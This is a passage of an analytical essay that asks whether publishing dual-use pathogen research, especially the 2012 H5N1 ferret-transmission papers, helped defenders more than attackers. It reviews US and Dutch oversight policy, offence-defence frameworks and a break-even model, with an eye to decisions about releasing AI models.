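# Did publishing dangerous biological research help defenders more than attackers? The evidence, and what it implies for releasing AI

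## What dual-use research is and how its publication is governed

Dual-use research is done for a good purpose, but others could use its results to cause serious harm. In biology, the typical case is an experiment on a dangerous virus or bacterium. A finding about how a germ spreads or resists a drug can help a health agency prepare for an epidemic, but it can also help someone start one. Scientists, journals and governments have argued for about twenty-five years over whether to publish such findings. Their arguments have mostly been about what might happen, but there is now enough of a record to ask whether defenders or attackers have benefited more from the published work. The answer is also relevant to artificial intelligence, where developers have to decide whether to release a model for anyone to download and whether to publish research on what such models can do.

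Much of the argument concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Much of this research is routine biology. The dispute is over experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, and nobody has found a lasting way to distinguish these from the rest. The drafters of a 2024 US policy avoided the term because it was vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, counts six rewrites of the official definition in thirteen years.

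An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Detailed instructions can be hazardous, but so can the news that something is possible, since a rival then knows that the effort can succeed. An attention hazard arises when a warning or debate draws attackers to an option they had overlooked. A scientist who raises the alarm about a paper may therefore draw more attention to it than its publication did. Scientists who defend publication despite these hazards usually argue that it leads to better or earlier countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs, tests and other measures that reduce the harm of a disease.

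### Three decisions, and one danger among two

This research involves three separate decisions, though people often argue about it as if there were only one. A funder and a laboratory first decide whether to do the experiment. Once they have a result, the authors and a journal decide whether to publish it. If they publish, they also decide how much detail to print, and they may share the finding with everyone but the methods with only some readers.

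Arguments about one of these decisions do not carry over to the others. Someone might think an experiment was reckless but still want health agencies to have the result now that it exists, or think the experiment was well worth doing and object only to publishing the methods. The same applies to benefits. If a finding helped an agency improve a vaccine, that supports having done the experiment, but it supports publication only if a private briefing to the agency would have worked less well.

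The question here is publication and deliberate misuse. Laboratory accidents are a separate matter, although much of the public dispute, including the one over the origin of COVID-19, is about them. The current US rules, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), use "biosafety" to cover unintentional exposure and release, and "biosecurity" to cover theft, misuse and intentional release. Publication has little to do with a leak from the laboratory that did the work. Other laboratories may repeat a published experiment and have accidents of their own, but the remedy for that is mainly better containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, is handling containment separately, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft biosafety policy for all research with biohazards.

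### American oversight from 2004 to 2025

In 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, the US government announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on dual-use research. The board could recommend that authors leave something out of a paper but could not order them to.

The US government tightened its rules after a dispute over bird flu experiments began in 2011. In 2012 it told its own agencies to review the dual-use research they funded, and in February 2013 it proposed duties for universities as well. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, ties that proposal directly to the bird flu controversy. The final version, released in September 2014, covered work with 15 listed pathogens and required federally funded scientists to alert their institutions to possible dual-use problems, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research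 Regs Released*. Officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on those pathogens and found only a handful that needed special attention, the Washington Examiner reported in *US issues new rules for university germ research*.

Weeks later the White House went further and stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the government resumed funding but added extra review for grants that proposed to make viruses more dangerous (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017).

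In May 2024 the White House brought dual-use research in general and research on what it now called "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" under one policy. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the policy would cover more experiments than before, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control of this research, gave the policy an A minus when Zimmer and Mueller (2024) asked him. He was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects. GAO, Congress's audit office, made a similar complaint in the title of its report *High Risk Research* (2026).

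The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH's working definition, reproduced in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025), included research that makes a disease-causing agent more pathogenic or more transmissible. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, announced that the agency would terminate or suspend such work, and in July NIH suspended funding for 40 experiments.

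Even critics of the research disagreed about the order. Reason (2025) quoted the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, one of the fiercest critics, calling it a "major step", while others regretted that it did not ban funding immediately. The list of suspended projects gave some support to scientists who feared overreach. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, about half of the 40 projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so specialists do not usually consider it a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other projects involved antibodies and did not use pathogens directly.

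All these measures worked mainly through money and review. None gave the government power to stop a journal from printing an unclassified paper.

### The policy of July 2026

The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. The White House science office approved it on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says it includes, "for the first time, an explicit prohibition" on dangerous gain-of-function research. The prohibition applies to federal funding, and extending it to private funding would take new legislation.

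A project falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". In broad terms the seven outcomes are:

- a more harmful agent
- weaker immunity or less effective vaccines
- resistance to treatment, or evasion of detection
- greater stability or easier spread
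- a change in which hosts or tissues the agent infects
- a more susceptible host population
- the re-creation of an eradicated or extinct agent

The list closely follows the seven kinds of experiment that triggered a review under the 2012 policy. But a match can now rule out federal money altogether, and the rules now cover any biological agent instead of a fixed list of pathogens. If a project only might lead to one of the seven outcomes, a new independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

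Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the policy. Scientists may build biological models and software, and may even design new biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. A proposal to make such an agent in the laboratory is covered. For the exempt work, the White House has promised an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI overlap. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy alludes to AI's risks but does not ban its use in hazardous projects outright. A computational result can therefore go to a journal without review under the policy, even if the same result from a laboratory would worry a reviewer.

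The policy regulates publication lightly. If a journal advises authors to flag covered research, the authors must describe in their cover letter the precautions they took and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for such papers, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review, but the policy requires neither. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), adds that the policy is not meant to impede researchers' ability to publish basic or applied research.

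Two less prominent provisions may matter more. Before receiving money for a reviewed project, a scientist must agree to a plan that can include notifying journal publishers before submission and other controls on sharing information. A funder can therefore attach conditions to a paper years before anyone writes it. The definition of "significant negative societal consequences" also includes information hazards, a term the U.S. Government text does not define. On a plain reading, officials could refuse to fund an experiment because of what its results would teach, which would leave nothing to publish.

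### Objections, and the state of implementation

The American Society for Microbiology, the field's main professional body, objected within a day. ASM (2026) supported strong oversight but called the definitions broad, the penalties high, and the line between banned research and research that only needs review ambiguous. It predicted that the ban would "inhibit national preparedness". In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness.

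The complaint about ambiguity looks right. The policy forbids research that carries a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, and requires review of research that experts would expect to produce one with "a non-trivial likelihood". It doesn't define where non-trivial becomes substantial, and a scientist who guesses wrong may lose five years of funding. Lipsitch, who wants tighter rules, has a similar worry. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, an excerpt from the *Science* report, he expects that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, makes the more basic point, which 虎嗅网 also carries, that researchers do experiments because they cannot always predict the results.

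Infection-control specialists consulted for Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) had more mixed reactions. One thought that ending the funding would undermine the primary defence against new infections, another asked what gap the new review board was supposed to fill, and a third welcomed the emphasis on careful oversight. The policy addresses part of ASM's objection by keeping the development of medical countermeasures lawful and calling for a project's contribution to them to be weighed against its risks. These provisions do not help basic research whose use for a vaccine, if any, becomes clear only later.

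It is uncertain how much of this is in force. The text gives agencies 120 days to issue implementing guidance in one passage (17 November 2026) and 180 days in another (16 January 2027). Most commentators, including Cobb in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), use the shorter deadline. The independent review body was due in October. Harvard Medical School's compliance page *Immediate*, which has entries as late as 16 November, still listed NIH's requirements as pending, although NIH had by then issued guidance on a separate policy about synthetic DNA orders. It is unclear whether NIH or any other agency has since met the deadline. The research that NIH flagged in 2025 remains on hold and, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), can resume only when both the guidance and the review body exist.

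### What counts as documented

ASM predicts that less of this research will worsen preparedness, while the administration predicts that more of it will endanger American lives. Past publications offer a partial check on both predictions, provided that benefits and harms are held to the same standard of proof.

A documented benefit is a change in a decision, product or practice outside the laboratory that did the work, with some record of the reason for it. For example, a health agency might pick a different vaccine candidate, a manufacturer might alter a test, or a surveillance network might begin to look for something it had ignored. The record could be meeting minutes, a procurement document or an account from the person who decided. Authors' forecasts of usefulness do not count, and neither do citations, because a paper can be cited hundreds of times without reaching anyone who makes a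 vaccine. To count as a benefit of publication, the change must be traceable to the published paper. If the scientists had already told the agency the result by telephone, the research helped but publication may have added nothing.

Misuse is documented only if investigators, a court or a weapons programme's own records have shown that an attacker used the work. Using a paper means that it changed what the attacker tried to do, even if the attempt failed; a suspect's owning a copy is evidence only of interest. An expert's warning that a paper could serve as a blueprint is a forecast, and deserves the same caution as its authors' forecast that the work will lead to a vaccine.

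The two tests are equally strict, but benefits are easier to find evidence for than misuse, because health agencies have good reason to announce successes and attackers have good reason to hide what they read. Finding no benefits is therefore stronger evidence against publication than finding no misuse is for it. Some of the bias runs the other way, since a benefit may be small and involve so many people that nobody records which paper changed a decision. Counting cases cannot settle the question either, because a single successful attack with a contagious agent could outweigh many modest improvements.

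## When publishing a finding should help defenders more than attackers

Few cases are documented, so it helps to know in advance which features of a finding ought to favour defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the fullest answer. It grew out of a 2019 dispute over the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The paper considers only whether publishing a piece of research increases or reduces the harm from misuse, so anyone who uses its answer has to account separately for the other benefits of publication, such as faster scientific progress.

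### What attackers gain

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider counterfactual possession, which means attackers would have had the knowledge even if nobody had published it. A weapons programme might make the discovery itself, steal it, or get it from another attacker. The more likely this is, the less a paper adds. They then consider absorption capacity, the ability to understand and use published knowledge. This depends on the reader's training, money and equipment. It also depends on how much detail the paper gives, because following a full account of the methods takes less skill than working from the result alone.

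Together these factors imply that publication most helps attackers of middling ability, who are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A state programme with experienced virologists may well make the discovery without help, and someone with no laboratory training cannot use the paper however clear it is. A group with one or two trained biologists might fall between them, able to repeat the work but never to have done it first. The zone also moves, because as equipment gets cheaper and techniques get easier, more people become able to use an old paper, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

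*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that scientists can share an easily rediscovered hazard widely if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because those attackers probably know it already or soon will. But publishing even an easy discovery is risky if the likely attackers are many and unskilled, since many of them would never have made it on their own. Attackers also tend to need several pieces of information, and the most dangerous piece to publish is the one that is hardest to find. That piece could be a technique with many uses, or tacit knowledge (skill learned by practice that written instructions don't convey), rather than an experimental result.

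This weakens a common defence of disputed papers, that any competent specialist could have predicted the result. Publication helps other readers more than it helps competent specialists.

Scientists also argue that if they withhold a result, a rival laboratory will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this from counterfactual possession and count only what attackers would learn from outside the scientific community. A laboratory may be right about its rivals, but if they all reason this way, they will all publish something that they would have done better to withhold together. The framework is about what a research community should do, and a community can't justify publishing a result on the grounds that its own members would publish it anyway. The exclusion makes the framework less useful to an individual scientist, because withholding a result that three other groups are about to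 publish protects nobody for long. The framework is better suited to journals, funders and professional societies, which can influence all four groups.

### What defenders gain

The same two factors apply to defenders. A health agency may learn nothing from a paper because it already knows of the danger, or it may lack the staff to act on what it reads. But understanding a danger does not remove it, so Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors for defenders: how many extra people start work on a fix after publication, whether an effective fix exists, and how much it costs to get the fix to everyone who needs it.

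Defenders need all of these factors together. A thousand extra researchers achieve little if no fix is possible, and a fix achieves little if it isn't used. For example, hepatitis C drugs cure about 95% of the patients who receive them, yet health systems badly underuse them. Lederman and Greenspan (2024) discussed this problem with Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious-disease institute for decades, in *Dr. Anthony Fauci Shares Insights on His Career and Leadership*. Attackers face obstacles too, but unlike defenders, they don't have to reach everyone.

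### Two earlier models

Shevlane and Dafoe built on work about security in general. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) noted that the programmers' slogan "no security through obscurity" and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" cannot both hold everywhere. He sorted disclosures by how much they help attackers and defenders. He used open-source software as his model for disclosure that mainly helps defenders, and military plans for disclosure that mainly helps attackers. He called disclosure that helps both sides information sharing, and considered the information effectively in the public domain already when disclosure helps neither.

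Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. Anyone can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program many times and learn from each attempt, so hiding the design soon stops helping. Aitel (2004), a security specialist, objected that Swire treated computer and physical security as too similar, because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice that someone has broken into their computer. Biology is closer to Swire's military case in one respect. Trying to make a biological weapon is slow, expensive and dangerous for the attackers, so they cannot easily learn by trial and error what they could have read in a paper. By this reasoning, secrecy should stay useful for longer in biology than in software.

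Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, modelled a government and a terrorist group searching for weak points in the same society. Releasing general information speeds up both searches. A longer search hurts the terrorists, because they have to support their operatives and because the government repairs weaknesses in the meantime. If the government's side finds and repairs weaknesses much faster than the terrorists find them, release reduces expected losses even though the terrorists learn from it too. Any release does harm if the terrorists are much faster, but Shapiro and Siegel think this is unlikely because a whole society has more analysts than a clandestine group. They note, however, that groups with a safe haven, such as al-Qaeda in Afghanistan in the 1990s, have done their own research.

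One of their examples is the fingerprint system that screened visitors to the United States. Outside researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to find a weakness in the system and a fix that worked even if terrorists knew exactly how the system operated. The officials running it had never considered the problem, so they could not have briefed the right experts in private. Shapiro and Siegel see this as a general problem with selective sharing, because officials often do not know who could help or what those people would need to see.

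In the model, publishing a weakness that the government already knows about makes terrorists more likely to learn of it but makes their attack less likely to succeed. Publishing is most attractive when terrorists probably knew already and when better understanding would make the target sturdier. Shapiro and Siegel apply this to the genomes of disease agents. Terrorists could use them, but drug companies can use them to develop vaccines faster, which lets the government spend less on stockpiles. In the model, protecting one target can also divert attackers to another, so a vaccine against one germ may only lead an attacker to choose a different one.

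### Why a pathogen is not like a software flaw

Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that disclosing a software flaw often favours defence, but they expect the balance to differ from field to field. A company that learns of a flaw can often release a patch within weeks, because its engineers have the code, can test the patch on their own machines, and can send it to millions of users at almost no cost. Many users are slow to install it, however. Under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the company before they tell the public, so the patch can be ready before most attackers hear of the flaw.

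A pathogen exploits the human body, and nobody can issue a corrected version of the body. A vaccine takes months at best. Chinese scientists posted the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Western regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, a record. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and health workers had to inject them. Some vaccines never arrive. Researchers began trials of HIV vaccines in the late 1980s, and in 2024 Fauci told Lederman and Greenspan that an effective one was more likely to be ten years away than five. Drugs can be a countermeasure where there is no vaccine, and HIV drugs now bring patients' survival close to normal, but most early patients died before those drugs existed.

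The delay matters because attackers can act on a paper as soon as they understand it, while defenders have to wait for the countermeasure. Until then, publication mostly adds risk, except where defenders can act on the finding at once, such as by watching for a newly recognised danger or buying more of a drug that already works.

### Proliferation, or a warning about nature

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that credibly identifying a virus that could cause a pandemic helps attackers more than defenders from the start. He considers it an act of proliferation, like spreading the means to build a nuclear weapon. He made this case to Congress in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction* (Esvelt, 2021). He also pointed out that COVID-19 had killed more Americans than combat in all the country's wars,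 and argued that pandemics had become a problem for national security as well as public health.

The reasoning fits Shevlane and Dafoe's terms closely. Animals carry many viruses, but almost none could cause a pandemic. An attacker who doesn't know which ones could has no weapon and no easy way to find out. Scientists who publish the answer give the information that was hardest to find to everyone with the skill to make a virus, a group that grows as the technology improves. Esvelt's earlier paper, *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018), describes a further effect of publishing. After scientists published their reconstruction of an extinct relative of smallpox, press coverage spelled out the implications to a much wider audience.

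*Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, a response to the same experiment, rejects the argument that such work is justified because it proves that a threat is real. By that logic, scientists could create a new pandemic risk to show that one exists.

The opposing view is that a pandemic is more likely to arise naturally than from an attack, and withholding a paper does nothing to prevent a natural one. Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist who led one of the disputed bird flu experiments, argued that countries had to know what to look for so that they could stamp out a dangerous strain early. He also doubted that terrorists would use his work because, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he thought they had "much, much easier" options. In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) say that research in virology,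 immunology and related fields has greatly improved the world's readiness for pandemics, but they add that the risk of misuse may grow as biotechnology becomes more powerful and easier to obtain.

Fouchier's remark about terrorists is convincing for a group that wants to kill a limited number of people and frighten the rest, but less so for someone who wants a pandemic, because the easier options don't spread from person to person. Esvelt's argument is weakest where it treats an unidentified virus as harmless. If the virus exists in animals, it may reach people whether or not anyone has studied it, and a warning could save time, though how much is disputed. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, lists critics' reasons for expecting little: the strain that emerges may differ from the one in the laboratory, international surveillance may be too weak to catch it in time, and health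 agencies may be unable to contain pandemic influenza even if they catch it.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a deliberate epidemic is 1% a year, and that publishing a certain finding would raise it to 1.2% but let defenders cut the losses from such an epidemic by a fraction *d*. If an epidemic causes losses of *L* without the improved defence, the expected yearly loss is 0.01*L* without publication and 0.012(1 − *d*)*L* with it. Publication therefore reduces the expected loss only if *d* is more than one sixth, or about 17%.

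Now add a 2% yearly risk of an equally bad natural outbreak, and suppose that the same defence works against it. The expected loss becomes 0.03*L* without publication and 0.032(1 − *d*)*L* with it, and publication pays once *d* exceeds about 6%. In general, the condition is

*d* > Δ / (*p* + Δ + *n*)

where *p* is the yearly risk of attack before publication, Δ is the amount by which publication raises it, and *n* is the yearly risk of a natural outbreak that the defence would also blunt. Publication has to do nothing about *n* except help people prepare for it, which is why a large *n* lowers the bar.

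The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Illustrative assumption | Break-even *d*, attacks only | Break-even *d*, natural outbreaks included |
|---|---|---|
| Attack risk rises from 1% to 1.2% | 17% | 6% |
| Attack risk doubles to 2% | 50% | 25% |
| Risk rises to 1.2%, but the defence arrives only halfway through a ten-year period | 33% | 12.5% |
| Risk rises to 1.2%, and an attack is ten times as bad as a natural outbreak | 17% | 14% |

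The last row poses the biggest problem for advocates of publication. If a deliberate epidemic could be far worse than anything nature is likely to produce, the natural threat adds little to the case for publishing.

All these thresholds also assume that defenders would otherwise learn nothing. If a private briefing would have cut losses by 10% without informing any attacker, publication in the 6% case would have to cut them by about 16% to do better than the briefing. Most papers would raise the risk of attack by much less than a fifth and cut the losses from every epidemic by much less than 6%, and for them the decision depends on the ratio of the two effects.

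Much of the case for publishing dangerous biological research therefore depends on the natural threat. Fixes in biology are slow and expensive, but they can also protect people from diseases that no attacker released. Software has no real counterpart to this threat, because somebody has to write an attack on a computer, so the case for disclosing software flaws rests on patches being quick and cheap. In biology, *n* is close to zero when a finding concerns an eradicated disease such as smallpox, or a trait that a germ is unlikely to acquire outside a laboratory. The case for publishing such a finding has to rest on defense against attackers alone.

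Institutions rarely have probabilities to put into such a formula, so they use scores. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure, devised for the RAND research organisation, in which scientists rate the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from one to five. A grid then converts the two ratings into a recommendation, which ranges from full release to not doing the work. For example, a project that scores three for likelihood and two for consequences may go ahead, but the scientists should publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. The procedure is quick and leaves a record, but its designers warn that it works worst for rare and severe events. A grid may put a risk of 0.01% in the same box as a risk of 1%, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. For rare and severe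 events such as pandemics, the designers suggest calculating expected losses more directly.

### What would tell the two sides apart

According to a December 2023 editorial, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, the field never resolved the dispute between those who thought the bird flu experiments were too dangerous and those who thought they were critical for preparedness. Each side bases its argument on a catastrophe that has not happened, but the two sides also expect different things from the record so far.

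If publication mainly helps defenders, there should be documented benefits that depended on it, and the strains that later spread in nature should resemble the ones scientists had flagged. If the critics are right, the two groups of strains will have little in common, and vaccine makers will have worked much as they did before.

Esvelt's argument implies that people who want biological weapons follow the scientific literature, change their plans when it changes, and fail because they lack knowledge that a paper could supply. Fouchier's implies that they prefer older, simpler means and fail because they lack skill. A record that favours Fouchier would be reassuring about past attackers but less so about future ones, because Esvelt's concern is that the number of capable people is growing. A better test of that concern is whether people with modest training are increasingly able to repeat published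 work without expert help.

Timing is easier to measure than motive. For any disputed paper, we can compare how long other laboratories took to repeat the result with how long defenders took to turn it into a countermeasure. If repetition takes two years and the countermeasure takes ten, the countermeasure has to be very good to make up for the eight years when others could repeat the result but defenders didn't yet have the countermeasure.

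## The bird flu papers of 2012 and what became of their promised benefits

The fullest record for testing these expectations comes from two experiments on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Teams led by Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which react to flu much as people do. NIH helped fund both experiments. The papers came out in full in 2012, and their supporters expected them to improve surveillance, speed up vaccines and prove that the threat was real.

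### How both papers came to appear in full

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before either paper was published. He told the audience that someone had convinced him to do something "really, really stupid", and the speech caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The news that H5N1 could gain this ability was therefore public before officials began to discuss what to withhold, so they could protect only the details.

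In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) unanimously advised that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions of the bird flu papers without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. In a January 2012 article, the board's members called this advice "unprecedented" for the life sciences and judged that full publication could do more harm than good. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the article and the other official statements.

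The authors and journals agreed to the cuts, provided someone set up a way to get the full data to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. Butler described the arrangement in *Caution Urged for Mutant H5N1 Avian Flu Work* in January 2012, when officials were still trying to build it. That month, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a 60-day pause in making such viruses.

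In February the World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened versions of the papers under tight security. The group preferred full publication on public health grounds, but first wanted a safety review and a plan for explaining the research to the public.

NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the work in the near term, because neither virus appeared to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. New field data had also persuaded them that surveillance could use the findings,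 and they feared other countries would see the United States as withholding health information. Their one condition was that Fouchier add nothing that would help someone make a highly dangerous virus that could spread through the air.

The six dissenters read the same manuscript and thought it would enable misuse in the near term, because Fouchier's virus seemed to them as dangerous as the natural one. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve along a different path and too much attention to the laboratory's changes could distract surveillance teams from the ones that mattered.

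On the first point, a later description fits the majority's reading better. The virologist Angela Rasmussen told Undark, for its article *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), that none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died. But in the same article Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had sat on the board, warned against assuming that a virus always becomes milder as it becomes more contagious.

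Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist and one of the six, complained in a letter to NIH that the agency had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred" and had presented a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits (CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision*). NIH denied this and replied that Osterholm had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the revised papers and not to reconsider the advice on the originals (CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*). The health secretary and NIH's director accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

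### The option missing from the vote

In December the board had wanted qualified experts to have access to details withheld from the public. According to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had in effect removed that option by March, so members had to choose between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Osterholm wrote that this merely "kicked the can down the road", since further papers would raise the same problem.

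The reasons came largely from the Geneva meeting. No system for managed access existed, and the participants did not think anyone could build one quickly. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, which organisation would be in charge, and how to send the details to laboratories in many countries without a leak. National and international law complicated these decisions. The participants also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details, because neither team had used new methods.

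The practical obstacles were real, but the last argument is weaker than it looks, because by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning the cuts would mainly have hindered less expert readers.

The participants also said that public health needs were too urgent to wait. Fauci, whose institute at NIH had backed the research, had seen less urgency a few weeks earlier. "What's the rush?" he asked Butler, adding that the value of the studies would probably emerge in the longer term. The first known use of the findings by a health agency was in 2013, so spending a few months building a system might have done little harm.

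The 12 to 6 vote is therefore evidence that most members preferred full publication to none, but not that they preferred it to managed access. Both the majority and the minority said the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive results selectively, and *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records that the chair had never meant the December advice to keep the details from people with a legitimate need for them.

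### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also decided that sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal was an export that needed a licence. European Union rules from 2009, meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, require a licence to export certain dangerous agents and the technical data about them. In March 2012 a Dutch newspaper reported that Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, thought the government could prevent publication by refusing the licence (CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*).

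Fouchier at first resisted applying for a licence, although publishing without one could have brought up to six years in prison. He then applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April. Erasmus sued anyway to overturn the requirement, arguing that the rules exempt basic research and information already in the public domain.

In September 2013 a district court sided with the government. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court reasoned that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and so went beyond basic research. It also said that scientists have no right to decide which of their work is basic. Fouchier replied that by this reasoning hundreds of papers a year across the European Union would need permits. He also noted that the ruling did not cover his planned work on H7N9, another bird flu that had just begun to kill people in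 China, because that virus was not on the list.

The promised benefits made it harder for Fouchier to claim an exemption for research without a practical goal. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity specialist, told Arms Control Law that Fouchier had called his work fundamental research in the legal dispute but had elsewhere presented it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015. The date is 22 June in a Dutch presentation on the case (UNODA 2021) and 15 July in Arms Control Law. The judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had received the licence in dispute. They did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a licence for a manuscript. As far as van der Bruggen knew, neither court settled what the rules mean for digital publication within Europe, which reaches the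 rest of the world within minutes.

The government took the outcome as support for its approach, and van der Bruggen said most people assumed that scientists still needed a licence. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had proposed an independent commission to advise researchers before such conflicts arose, but the government had rejected the idea in October 2014. The American government had no legal power to stop the paper, while the Dutch government claimed that power and then allowed publication.

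### Surveillance: useful markers, uncertain predictions

Fouchier, NIH and most of the board expected that health agencies could look for the reported genetic changes in animal samples and respond before an outbreak grew.

More than a dozen flu experts told Butler in January 2012 that the work was valuable basic science, but that surveillance systems were ill-equipped to use it. In the previous year, laboratories worldwide had sent the main public database partial genetic sequences from only 160 H5N1 samples, often months or years after collecting them. The database held partial sequences from 24 such samples from pigs, a likely source of a human pandemic. Ilaria Capua, an Italian specialist in animal flu, did not think anyone could spot a dangerous change in time to stop a pandemic "with the surveillance we have now". Fauci said surveillance would be the immediate benefit "in a perfect world"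 but would be difficult in practice.

Fouchier answered that many countries collected more data than they deposited, and that a warning that came a few weeks late might be better than none. That is true, but someone would still have had to act on the warning. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimated that eliminating H5N1 from the countries where it was entrenched would take at least ten years with the resources available.

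A *Nature* editorial, summarised in CIDRAP's *Experts* (2012), told scientists to be "more modest and realistic with their claims" about short-term health benefits. It called the research vital basic science, but said that unknown changes probably outnumbered the known ones and that the risks of the work seemed to far outweigh its benefits in the short term. *Nature* was then waiting to publish Kawaoka's paper, so it had no obvious motive to belittle the work.

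Health agencies did use the findings. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiles a reference list of genetic markers that may signal danger in H5N1. Adam, Magee and colleagues note in *Does influenza pandemic preparedness and mitigation require gain-of-function research?* (2017) that the list draws on numerous gain-of-function studies. It is hard to say how much of it depends on the two papers, because earlier laboratory work had already linked many of the same changes to adaptation to mammals, and Butler reported that all the changes in Fouchier's virus had appeared separately in wild viruses. The new finding in the 2012 papers was that such changes, in combination, allowed the virus to spread through the air between mammals.

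The CDC also built the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, which scores animal flu viruses to help officials decide which ones should get money and attention first. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis described it at a December 2014 symposium, according to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). Experts score each virus partly on whether it spreads in laboratory animals or carries markers suggesting that it could. She credited gain-of-function research for the knowledge of those markers, but said that some of it might go back to the 1970s. When another participant asked how accurate the tool had been, Ruben Donis of the CDC replied by explaining its purpose. Adam and colleagues report that the tool gives most weight to whether a virus has already infected people, which officials learn from patients rather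 than ferret experiments.

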